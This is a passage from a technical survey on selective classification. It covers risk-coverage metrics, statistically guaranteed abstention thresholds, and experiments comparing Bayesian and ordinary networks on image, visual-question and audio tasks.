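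Averaging networks can improve the ranking while worsening the calibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared one small transformer with the average of two on 917 images of cervical cells. After temperature scaling, the averaged pair had a higher calibration error, 0.034 against 0.025. But its selective risk averaged over all coverages was about half as large, 0.0022 against 0.0045, and was lower in each of the five splits of the data. The accuracies, 97.3% and 96.6%, did not differ significantly. Albzour and Lam argue that averaging pulls confidences towards the middle of the range, which hurts calibration here, but also suppresses confident errors that only one network makes.

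They scaled each network with its own temperature before averaging. With only two classes, this can still change the ranking, and even the predicted class, because the temperatures alter each network's contribution to the average. The pair's accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.3% with temperature scaling, while the single network's stayed the same.

Another way to look for ranking errors is to train a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained such a predictor on the internal features of a ResNet-18 and compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, the predictor improved little during training. On CIFAR-100, it improved a good deal on plain softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all on the ensemble. The features evidently contained information about errors that was missing from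 the softmax output. But better calibration also lowers squared error, so an improvement does not by itself prove that the confidence ranks the inputs badly.

### Summary measures

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number so they can compare many scores. The definitions below use simple averages over the ten possible coverages in the ten-input example.

**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk:

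AURC = (1/N) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k

The risks are zero at the first four coverages and then 0.200, 0.167, 0.143, 0.250, 0.222 and 0.300. Their mean is the AURC, 0.128. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is one minus the AURC, or 0.872.

**Excess AURC** is the AURC minus the AURC that the same predictions would have in a perfect order. With all seven right answers ahead of the three errors, the risks are zero up to coverage 0.7, and then 0.125, 0.222 and 0.300. The average of all ten risks is 0.065, so the excess is 0.063, which equals the average of the gap column in the earlier table. The "average gap" in the CIFAR-100 comparison is the same measure.

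**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers form 21 right-wrong pairs. The error at input 5 has four right answers above it, the error at input 8 has six, and the error at input 10 has seven. So 17 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

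**AUGRC**, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It replaces the selective risk with the generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs, answered or not:

generalised risk = coverage × selective risk = (number of wrong answers given) / N

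In the example this is zero four times, then 0.1 three times, 0.2 twice and 0.3 once. The average is 0.10.

**Coverage at risk** is the largest coverage at which the selective risk is within a stated limit. In the example, it is 0.4 for a limit of 1%, written C@1%. It is 0.7 for a limit of 15%, even though the risk is higher than 15% at coverages 0.5 and 0.6.

Traub and colleagues derive a formula that links AUGRC to the AUROC and the full-coverage accuracy a:

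AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For the ten inputs this gives 0.085 instead of 0.10. The formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, whereas the simple average uses the height at the end of each step. The difference is (1 − a)/(2N), which is negligible on a test set of ordinary size. Small differences in method can still matter when comparing published figures. For example, Albzour and Lam divide the area by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/N to 1, and this makes their AURC slightly larger.

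### When the measures disagree

These measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. The table adds three invented cases to the ten-input network. In the "corrected" case, further training corrects the network's least confident error, on input 10, and changes nothing else. Network A is wrong on its most confident prediction and its two least confident ones. Network B is wrong on its fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth most confident predictions.

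| Network | Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC | AUROC | C@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| Corrected | 0.80 | 0.118 | 0.087 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.256 | 0.143 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.3 |

The corrected network is at least as accurate as the original at every coverage. Yet it scores worse on both AUROC, which falls from 0.81 to 0.63, and excess AURC, which rises from 0.063 to 0.087. This is because the extra training fixed the easiest error to detect, and the two remaining errors are harder to separate from the correct answers. AUROC and excess AURC are therefore poor measures for choosing between networks with different accuracies.

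Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but according to Traub and colleagues, both Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva had already shown that it does not. Its value for a random score, for example, depends on accuracy. On a large test set, a random score has an AURC of 1 − a, and a perfect order has (1 − a) + a ln a, so the excess of a random score is −a ln a. For a network with 95% accuracy, this is 0.049, which is lower than the excess of the ten-input network, even though that network's score has an AUROC of 0.81 and a random score carries no information. Cattelan and Silva proposed rescaling the excess to a fixed range. Traub and colleagues object that rescaling does not change the relative weights AURC gives to errors.

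Those weights are the subject of their main criticism. An error at position t in the confidence order raises the selective risk at every coverage from t/N upwards, by 1/k when the network answers k inputs. Its contributions to the two averages are

to AURC: (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N)

to AUGRC: (N − t + 1)/N²

With 10,000 test inputs, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC. Network A has higher accuracy and AUROC than network B, but its one very confident error gives it a worse AURC. Traub and colleagues constructed a similar case from 20 predictions. AUGRC cannot produce this reversal because, by their formula, it always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

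They also found a reversal in real results on CIFAR-10, where they compared the predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with the confidence score of Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. Deep Gamblers had better accuracy and AUROC, but the dropout network had better AURC. Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors, all within the most confident 27% of its predictions, produced the main peaks in its risk curve. For both methods, the images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in a test set can therefore decide a comparison by AURC.

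In a larger comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On test data like the training data, however, the same score, or the same tied scores, came first by both measures on all six. The choice of measure could also affect whether a Bayesian method seemed to help. On the image benchmark BREEDS, the largest probability averaged over dropout samples ranked fourth by AURC and the ordinary softmax output ranked seventh. By AUGRC they changed places, but their values were 0.00689 and 0.00686 respectively, a difference too small to show whether the Bayesian method helped.

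Traub and colleagues prefer AUGRC for comparing whole systems. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the network has answered, which is what a patient who receives an answer wants to know. Someone comparing systems does not yet know which cases each one will answer, so they argue that the relevant quantity is the probability that an input gets a wrong answer, with abstentions counted in the total.

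This is a good argument for using AUGRC in a general benchmark, but AUGRC is not the right measure for every user. Network B makes no errors up to coverage 0.3, while network A gets only two of its three most confident predictions right. A user who plans to answer only the safest 30% of cases should choose B, which has the better AURC but not the better AUGRC. At coverage 0.6 and above, A is more accurate. When the intended operating range is known, the part of the curve in that range is more informative than any average over all coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to that range.

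Coverage at risk directly measures how many predictions can be kept within a fixed error limit, and it can rank methods differently from AURC. In the variance-propagation experiments, four weight samples gave a worse average AURC than the mean weights but a higher C@1%. The weakness of coverage at risk is that very few errors can determine it. In the cervical-cell study, the single network classified 18.3% of the images before its first error, and the pair of networks classified 72.8%. The lower figure depends on one image. If the single network had been less confident about that image, its coverage would have extended to the next error.

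In their usual form, these measures all give every kind of error the same weight. The pair of networks made fewer errors than the single network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). For cervical screening, the measures would have to weight each error by its seriousness. The generalised risk would then be the total weight of the wrong answers given, divided by the number of all inputs, with no other change to the measure.

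## Choosing the threshold from held-out data

The accuracy-coverage curve shows what each threshold achieves, but the user still has to pick one. If the probabilities are calibrated and the user knows how much worse a wrong prediction is than an abstention, the user can calculate the threshold. Otherwise, the user can run the trained network on held-out data and choose the threshold from the results.

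### A threshold for a target coverage

Coverage is the easiest target to meet. To answer 80% of inputs, the user computes confidence scores for 1,000 held-out inputs and sets τ to the 800th highest score. This requires no labels. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the typical goal in the field as getting the best performance on the selected inputs at a fixed target coverage.

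Another sample of 1,000 inputs would give a slightly different 800th score. If no scores tie, the true coverage at the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so it usually lies between 77% and 82%. The number of referrals also varies from day to day. The clinic that can review 200 of its 1,000 daily scans would have to aim for about 170 referrals to have a 95% chance of staying within its limit on a given day. If no scan needs an answer before the day ends, the clinic can avoid both kinds of variation by waiting until then and referring the 200 scans with the lowest scores.

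### Why the best-looking threshold disappoints

Choosing a threshold to meet a target accuracy requires labels, because the user has to count errors. In this invented example, a network scores 1,000 held-out inputs, and each row gives the number of errors among the most confident inputs. The last two columns give upper limits on the true selective risk.

| Inputs accepted | Errors | Observed risk | 95% limit, one threshold | 95% limit, ten thresholds |
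|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 700 | 4 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

If the target is a selective risk of at most 1%, the user would naturally choose the threshold that accepts 800 inputs, but its true risk could be higher than 1%. If it were 1.2%, a sample of 800 accepted inputs would contain 9.6 errors on average, but would still have a 38% chance of containing eight or fewer and meeting the target. When several thresholds are near the limit, at least one is even more likely to pass by luck. The user then picks the passing threshold with the highest coverage, which favours thresholds where the sample happened to contain fewer errors than expected, so the error rate tends to be higher on new data.

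The 1,000 inputs used to choose the threshold can't also give an unbiased estimate of accuracy at that threshold. An unbiased estimate requires a separate test set and a threshold fixed before the user sees the test results. If the user tries another threshold on the same test set after a disappointing result, the test set is also being used to choose the threshold, and its estimate is no longer unbiased.

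Even an unbiased estimate has sampling error. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit is the error rate b at which a result as good as the observed one would have a probability of only 5%. For eight errors among 800 accepted inputs, it solves

Σ_{j=0}^{8} C(800, j) b^j (1 − b)^{800−j} = 0.05

which gives b ≈ 1.8%. This applies if the user had fixed the threshold beforehand. If the user tried ten thresholds, a simple correction divides the 5% among them and puts 0.005 on the right-hand side. The limit rises to about 2.3%, and the chance that any of the ten limits is too low is at most 5%.

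A separate test set avoids the correction but uses up data. If the user chooses the threshold on 500 of the inputs and tests it on the other 500, and it accepts 400 of those with four errors, the limit is again about 2.3%. Both methods need many inputs to support a low limit. For a limit of 1%, a single threshold must accept at least 299 inputs without an error, and a threshold chosen from ten on the same data must accept at least 528 without an error. The statistical term in Rabanser and Papernot's bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

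### A claim that the threshold does not depend on the data

Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, call the threshold for a given network "data-independent". Their preferred score is the difference between the two largest logits, divided by the absolute value of their sum. They drew random subsamples of between 10% and 100% of a test set and found that the threshold that let through 10% of the network's errors was the same for each subsample.

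Sampling theory predicts this result. The threshold is a quantile of the scores of the wrong answers, and random subsamples of one test set all estimate the same quantile, with some sampling noise. With 100 errors in a subsample, a threshold meant to let through 10% of errors would typically let through between 7% and 13%. The experiment used no data from another source, so it could not show whether the threshold would hold for such data.

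Taha and colleagues then conclude that the error rate among accepted predictions is also stable, but this does not follow from their experiment. If a new dataset has twice as many errors and 10% of them still pass the threshold, the number of accepted errors doubles.

Their formula for reaching a target accuracy has a separate problem. For a network with accuracy p and a target q, it allows

accepted errors = total errors × (1 − q)/(1 − p)

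With N inputs, the total number of errors is (1 − p)N, so the formula allows (1 − q)N errors. This limits errors as a share of all inputs, not of the accepted ones. At a target of 90% and a coverage of 0.54, the accuracy on the accepted inputs would be 1 − 0.1/0.54, or about 81%. Taha and colleagues report 80% at this target and coverage for a network that identifies relations between English words. For German words, also at a coverage of 0.54, they report 74%. The method came close to its targets mainly where the network was already accurate and coverage stayed high.

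### The guaranteed-risk algorithm

Given m held-out inputs, a target risk r* and a failure probability δ, the 2017 algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv searches for the lowest threshold whose binomial limit is below the target:

1. Sort the held-out inputs from lowest to highest score.
2. Use the score of the input in the middle of the current range as the threshold.
3. Count the errors among the inputs at or above it, and compute the binomial limit with δ/k in place of 0.05, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
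4. If the limit is below r*, continue in the half with lower thresholds to gain coverage. Otherwise continue in the half with higher thresholds.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its limit.

With 1,000 inputs, k is 10, so a total failure probability of 5% allows 0.5% for each step. The table shows the steps of the search in the invented example with a target of 2%, assuming that the sixth error is 731st in the confidence order.

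| Step | Inputs accepted | Errors | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 1.48% | passes |
| 2 | 750 | 6 | 2.07% | fails |
| 3 | 625 | 3 | 1.75% | passes |
| 4 | 687 | 4 | 1.82% | passes |
| 8 | 730 | 5 | 1.93% | passes |
| 10 | 731 | 6 | 2.13% | fails |

The second threshold fails even though its observed risk is only 0.8%. The last one also fails, but the algorithm as printed still returns it, with its limit of 2.13%. A user who needs to meet the 2% target should instead use the last threshold that passed, which gives a coverage of 0.73.

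The published proof is a sketch that treats the ten thresholds as fixed, but the algorithm takes them from the sample and chooses each one based on earlier results. If the grid of thresholds is fixed beforehand and the true risk never rises as the threshold goes up, dividing δ by ten is enough. A search that makes no wrong decisions follows one path of ten thresholds. If the search rejects a good threshold, it moves to stricter ones, which are also good, so the first bad threshold to pass must be on that path. This argument fails if the true risk can rise with the threshold.

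Geifman and El-Yaniv's main result in 2017 was on ImageNet, where they used about 25,000 images to set the threshold for a ResNet-50 and about as many to test it. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five. For a target error rate of 2% and a failure probability of 0.1%, the network answered 59% of the test images with an error rate of 1.89%. When only the top class counted, it answered 26% for the same target.

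With so many images, the guarantee reduced coverage only a little, because the observed risk could be as high as 1.81%. On CIFAR-100, with about 5,000 images and an older network, the observed risk had to fall to 1.19% to meet the same target. The network classified 21% of the test images and got 1.87% of those wrong, well above the error rate in the sample used to set the threshold.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

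Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests on a grid of thresholds fixed beforehand. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the selective risk exceeds the limit α. With n_τ accepted inputs and e errors, the p-value is the probability of at most e errors if the risk were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(n_τ, α) ≤ e)

For eight errors among 800 inputs and an error-rate limit of 2%, the p-value is about 0.02. If the user divides a 5% significance level equally among ten thresholds, each threshold needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so this one fails.

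Fixed-sequence testing uses the full 5% for each test instead of dividing it among the thresholds. The user tests the thresholds in an order chosen without looking at the held-out data, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

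In the example, thresholds that accept 500, 600, 700 and 800 inputs pass at a limit of 2%, and the one that accepts 900 fails. Coverage is therefore 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the guaranteed-risk algorithm. The sequence must start with a threshold that accepts at least 149 inputs, because one that accepts fewer can't pass at 2% even without an error and would end the search at once. The user can start at several thresholds by dividing the 5% among them.

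The guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the error rate on accepted inputs. It assumes that the held-out and future inputs are independent draws from the same population. It holds for all certified thresholds at once, so the user may choose the one with the highest coverage without further correction. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

Learn then Test can also limit several error rates together by requiring a threshold to pass a test for each. A hospital could limit missed cancers and false alarms separately; *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies this kind of joint control. On CIFAR-10, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 images to limit two rates at once with 90% probability: at most 5% of ordinary images could be rejected as unfamiliar, and at most 1% of accepted images could get a set of labels that omitted the true class.

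### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee in return for more coverage. It limits the average loss over repeated draws of the held-out data and a new input. It assumes only that these inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, and that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter.

The number of wrong answers has this property, so the method can limit the generalised risk, the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. With n held-out inputs, the user takes the lowest threshold at which

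(number of wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In the example, accepting 800 inputs gives 9/1,001, or 0.9%, which meets a limit of 1%. But at a coverage of 0.8, a generalised risk of 1% means that 1.25% of the answers are wrong.

Selective risk lacks the required property, because a stricter threshold can raise it, as in the ten-input example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee for this case. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for an abstention, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The user then chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit on held-out data, although this choice tends to do worse on new data. Angelopoulos proves that its average loss exceeds α by at most a margin β, which is small if removing any one held-out input barely changes the chosen threshold.

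On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, average accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it when the target risk was lowered by β. Learn then Test, set to meet the target with 90% probability, was much more conservative and varied more from sample to sample.

The margin β applies to the loss averaged over all inputs, so the margin for the answered inputs is β divided by coverage. At a coverage of 0.75, a β of 0.006 gives a margin of 0.008. The printed bound for selective accuracy omits this division. Also, β is estimated by resampling the held-out data, and Angelopoulos leaves a guarantee for that step to future work.

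An average guarantee suits an organisation that sets many thresholds and cares about their combined error rate. A hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for years relies on a single draw of the held-out data, so its error rate may be above the limit throughout. High-probability methods address this risk.

### Label sets and a minimum coverage

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026; first released in December 2025) uses two thresholds. The first accepts a target share of inputs by confidence. The second selects the classes in the answer for each accepted input, a set that may contain more than one class. The method limits how often these sets miss the true class, or a similar loss that falls as the sets grow.

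One version, SCRC-T, includes the new input when it computes the thresholds. This keeps the accepted inputs exchangeable and gives a guarantee that holds on average for them, but SCRC-T must recompute the thresholds for every new input. The other version, SCRC-I, computes the thresholds once. It assumes independent draws and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, using one safety margin for coverage and another for the number of misses.

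Because the user sets the coverage, a stricter risk limit leads to larger prediction sets rather than fewer answered inputs. With 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, a target coverage of 70% and a risk limit of 10%, SCRC-I's sets for accepted images contained about 2.5 of the ten classes on average. On retinal photographs with five grades of disease, the sets contained about 2.6 grades on average, which is less useful than a single diagnosis. Xu and colleagues also suggest searching for a first threshold that gives smaller sets, but their risk guarantee does not cover a threshold chosen this way.

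*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, June 2026) certifies that three bounds hold together with high probability. The selective risk is at most α, the coverage is at least π_min, and the utility, which is the value of the answers minus a penalty for abstentions, is at least a stated amount. Learn then Test had already combined limits on rejections and on errors among accepted inputs. Yu and Liu add the utility bound and a risk bound that is tighter when the loss varies little.

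The certificate assumes independent draws and requires separate data for training, for choosing the grid and for certification. With m pairs of thresholds in the grid, the certification set must contain at least

32 × log(32m/δ) / π_min

inputs. For 35 pairs, a failure probability of 5% and a coverage floor of 1%, this is about 32,000. If no pair passes, the method returns "infeasible". In one simulation with 480 runs, this happened in 330. None of the other 150 violated the limits.

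On COCO, a benchmark in which the network labels every pixel of a photograph, Yu and Liu certified 22 percentage points more coverage than a method with a simpler bound. On ADE20K, with a loss of either 0 or 1 for each image, their method did worse than the simpler one. Ordinary classification error is also either 0 or 1, and for a single threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial limit is the tightest available.

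The table applies the methods to the invented example, with a 5% failure probability for the methods that need one. The fourth column gives the smallest risk limit that the threshold accepting 800 inputs would meet, and the last column gives the coverage possible at a limit of 2%. The figures for the last two methods assume a grid of ten pairs.

| Method | Guarantee | Errors as a share of | Limit for the 800 inputs | Coverage at a 2% limit |
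|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking threshold | none | answered inputs | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Conformal risk control | average | all inputs | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 95% probability | answered inputs | 1.8% | 0.80 |
| Guaranteed-risk algorithm | 95% probability | answered inputs | 2.3% | 0.73 |
| Joint certificate | 95% probability | answered inputs | 5.3% | none |
| SCRC-I | 95% probability | accepted inputs (sets that miss the true class) | 8.7% | none |

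With 1,000 inputs, neither the joint certificate nor SCRC-I can certify a 2% risk limit at any coverage. Even if the network answered every input correctly, the lowest limits they could certify would be 2.2% for the joint certificate and 6.1% for SCRC-I. Both methods use general inequalities that also work for graded losses, and these inequalities require large samples when the risk limit is small.

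### What a better posterior adds

These guarantees hold even if the confidence score is poor. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score, so it may be the largest probability from a Bayesian network, an ordinary softmax output or a random number. With a random score, every threshold would have the same true risk as the whole network. If that risk were 5%, the methods would rarely certify a limit of 2%, so a user who required that limit would usually have to leave every input unanswered.

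A better posterior can therefore increase coverage, but the risk guarantee is valid without it. If the posterior ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably, the network can answer more inputs before it reaches the risk limit. Being Bayesian does not ensure a better ranking. At a coverage of 0.6 on ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv found an error rate of 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the Monte Carlo dropout score. Xu and colleagues compared four scores from ordinary networks and found that all four met the risk limits but produced label sets of different sizes.

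The user must fix the score before using the held-out labels and compute it the same way afterwards. For a Bayesian network, the number of weight samples must stay the same too, because drawing fewer tends to raise the confidences, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

A posterior predictive probability requires no held-out data and applies to the individual input, but it is trustworthy only if the model is right. The held-out guarantees hold even if the model is wrong, but they cover only the average over accepted inputs. In the example, the 800 accepted inputs have an observed risk of 1%, but the 100 least confident of them contain four of the eight errors, a rate of 4%. For a patient whose scan is in that group, 1% understates the chance of a mistake.

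The posterior can rank the inputs, and the errors on held-out data can determine the threshold. The guarantee then holds even if the posterior is poor, provided that new inputs come from the same population as the held-out data.

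## Experiments comparing Bayesian and ordinary networks

An error guarantee based on held-out data works with any confidence score, so the reason to use a Bayesian network would be that it makes fewer errors at the same coverage or answers more inputs within the same error limit. Experiments on images, sound, text and air pollution have had mixed results. These results depend heavily on the ordinary network used for comparison, because careful training, recalibration or a larger network can also raise accuracy at the same coverage.

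### Questions about pictures

Wieczorek and colleagues compared Bayesian and ordinary networks on NLVR2 and on VQAv2, where a network chooses among 3,129 possible answers to a question about a photograph. They fine-tuned ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 with AdamW and with IVON, repeating each training run with three random seeds. The ordinary baseline is an AdamW network with a threshold on its largest output probability. A second baseline runs the AdamW network 64 times with dropout. They also drew 64 weight samples from the IVON posterior. The table gives the coverage, in per cent, at a selective risk of at most 1%, and includes ViLT only for VQAv2.

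| Method | Passes | ViLT, VQAv2 | BEiT-3 base, VQAv2 | BEiT-3 large, VQAv2 | BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | BEiT-3 large, NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 11.6 | 41.1 |
| IVON, mean weights | 1 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 35.4 | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| AdamW with dropout | 64 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 16.0 | 44.7 |
| IVON, average probability | 64 | 19.2 | 23.9 | 36.0 | 22.2 | 48.2 |
| IVON, risk-averse score | 64 | 19.7 | 24.7 | 37.1 | 23.4 | 49.2 |

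With 64 samples and the risk-averse score, IVON answered 5 to 12 percentage points more of the questions than AdamW. It also beat dropout with the same number of passes. The advantage shrinks when the user tolerates more errors. At a 5% error limit, BEiT-3 large answered 64.7% of the VQAv2 questions with IVON and 63.2% with AdamW.

Better ranking of answers by confidence accounts for most of these gains. On VQAv2, the accuracy of the two methods at full coverage differed by at most 0.4 points. On NLVR2, BEiT-3 base was slightly less accurate with IVON (83.1% against 83.5%), yet its coverage at the 1% limit doubled. Accuracy rose by as much as a point only for BEiT-3 large on NLVR2, so the gain there reflects both better ranking and higher accuracy.

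Most of the extra answers were to harder kinds of question. For BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, coverage rose from 56% to 59% on yes-or-no questions, from 6.5% to 13.2% on questions with numerical answers, and from 20% to 27% on the remaining questions, which made up about half of the total.

These coverages are somewhat optimistic for every method because they use thresholds chosen on the test set. Wieczorek and colleagues also report a score that uses a threshold chosen on separate validation data. A right answer earns up to one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 100 points. IVON kept its advantage on this score, with BEiT-3 large reaching 23.2% of the maximum with IVON and 17.8% with AdamW.

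### Where the gain comes from

A network that uses only IVON's mean weights predicts in a single pass, as an ordinary network does. It still beat AdamW in four of the five columns. For BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, the mean weights alone raised coverage by 3.2 points, out of a total gain of 4.9. Most of that gain therefore came from training with IVON, which draws new weights at every step, and not from averaging over the posterior afterwards. For ViLT, the mean weights accounted for less than a third of the gain. ViLT's 64-sample results with IVON also combine posterior sampling with dropout, so they do not measure the effect of the IVON posterior alone.

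The exception was BEiT-3 large on NLVR2, where the mean weights' coverage was ten percentage points lower than AdamW's. At a limit of 5%, the mean weights again had higher coverage, 80.2% against 78.5%. Wieczorek and colleagues warn that results under strict limits are noisy on small datasets, where a few overconfident errors have a large effect.

The risk-averse score, which subtracts the standard deviation from the average probability, contributed less. It raised coverage by 0.4 to 1.2 points at the 1% limit and by up to 5.3 points at the 0.5% limit, but changed it by less than 0.2 points at the 5% limit. It is therefore worth using mainly when errors have very serious consequences, and it takes almost no extra computation once the samples exist.

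Differences in tuning may explain some of IVON's lead. Wieczorek and colleagues searched for good IVON settings but made only small changes to the published settings for BEiT-3 with AdamW. For both methods, they decided when to stop training by the average coverage at error limits from 1% to 5%. As training continued, coverage under strict limits began to fall first and accuracy last, so by the time accuracy peaks, the ranking of predictions by confidence may already have worsened.

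An ensemble of AdamW networks comes closer to IVON's performance than a single AdamW network does. With BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, three separately trained AdamW networks reached 37.0% coverage, almost the same as IVON's 37.1%, using three passes instead of 64. At the 5% limit, the ensemble had higher coverage than IVON (66.3% against 64.7%), helped by its higher accuracy at full coverage (79.5% against 78.9%). With ViLT, however, the ensemble reached only 12.3% coverage at the 1% limit, compared with IVON's 19.7%. IVON also scored higher than the BEiT-3 large ensemble under the 100-point penalty (23.2 against 19.8). The ensemble requires three training runs, while IVON requires one, which took 0.8% to 4.2% longer than AdamW's.

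Recalibration closes part of the gap with almost no extra computation. On VQAv2, vector scaling raised AdamW's coverage with BEiT-3 large from 32.2% to 34.5%, the same as 64 passes with dropout. It also raised IVON's coverage, to 37.8%. These results differ from what Rabanser and Papernot warn, that vector scaling makes the ranking worse, although the networks here score each answer separately instead of using a softmax.

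NLVR2 has only two possible answers, so temperature scaling cannot change how the inputs rank by confidence. It reduced the calibration error of BEiT-3 base with AdamW from 5.9 to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the recalibrated IVON network. Coverage at the 1% limit stayed at 11.6% for AdamW and 23.4% for IVON, so the IVON network could answer about twice as many questions even though the two were almost equally well calibrated.

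### Questions about sound

Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, tested IVON by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model with 3 billion parameters that also accepts audio, on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer, formed as the product of two thin matrices. The posterior covers only these corrections. The results are averaged over ten runs, and coverage is given as a percentage.

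| Questions | Error limit | AdamW | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammal sounds | 1% | 51.5 | 61.8 | 66.8 |
| Marine mammal sounds | 5% | 82.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| Order and timing of sounds | 1% | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Order and timing of sounds | 5% | 6.3 | 19.0 | 24.6 |
| Complex everyday scenes | 1% | 1.4 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Complex everyday scenes | 5% | 51.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

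The most striking result is the rise in coverage from 1.4% to 19.6% for complex scenes. The paper uses the usual definition of coverage at risk, so a user who tolerates errors in 1% of the answers could let the AdamW model answer 1.4% of the questions and the IVON model 19.6%. Chen describes the rise as the effect of "abstaining from just 1% of the most uncertain predictions", but a network that abstains on 1% of its inputs has a coverage of 99%.

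This difference depends on very few errors. The test has about 1,600 questions, so a coverage of 1.4% is about 22 answers, all of which must be correct to keep the error rate within 1%. A coverage of 19.6% is about 314 answers, with at most three errors. The AdamW model's most confident answers evidently included a few mistakes that the IVON model ranked lower or avoided. Coverage at the 5% limit depends less on individual questions, and it still rose considerably, from 51.4% to 67.1%.

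Accuracy on these questions rose only from 84.2% to 85.0%. If both models had ranked their answers perfectly, this difference would have reduced the AURC by about 0.1 percentage points. The AURC actually fell from 6.2% to 4.5%, so most of the improvement came from better ranking.

As with the picture questions, much of the benefit did not require sampling. The mean weights alone accounted for 16.5 of the 18.2 points gained on complex scenes at the 1% limit. Averaging over four or fewer samples could give lower coverage and accuracy than using the mean weights. Chen compared IVON only with AdamW, so the study does not show how an ensemble or a dropout network would have done.

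### Other ways to fine-tune language models

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared several Bayesian versions of LoRA on Qwen3 language models, with ten weight samples for each method that needed them. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ordinary fine-tuned models with temperature scaling were about as well calibrated as two leading Bayesian methods at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier would do better to collect validation data and adjust the temperature.

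This advice does not carry over directly to selective prediction, because the main comparisons behind it use accuracy, calibration error and log loss, not selective accuracy. On NLVR2, temperature scaling left selective accuracy unchanged.

The same study suggests that a posterior is more likely to help when training data is scarce. On Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence, the Bayesian methods had better calibration and log loss than ordinary fine-tuning when there were few training examples. Their results converged as the training set grew, as expected, since more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. Earlier tests often used questions that the pretrained model could already answer. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little room for any fine-tuning method to improve the results.

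When a model writes free text, there is no short list of classes whose probabilities it could average. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, instead measure how similar the texts from different weight samples are. Several networks drawn from an IVON posterior each write a few candidate texts, which form a set H. The score of a candidate y′ is

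score(y′) = (1/|H|) Σ_{y in H} u(y, y′)

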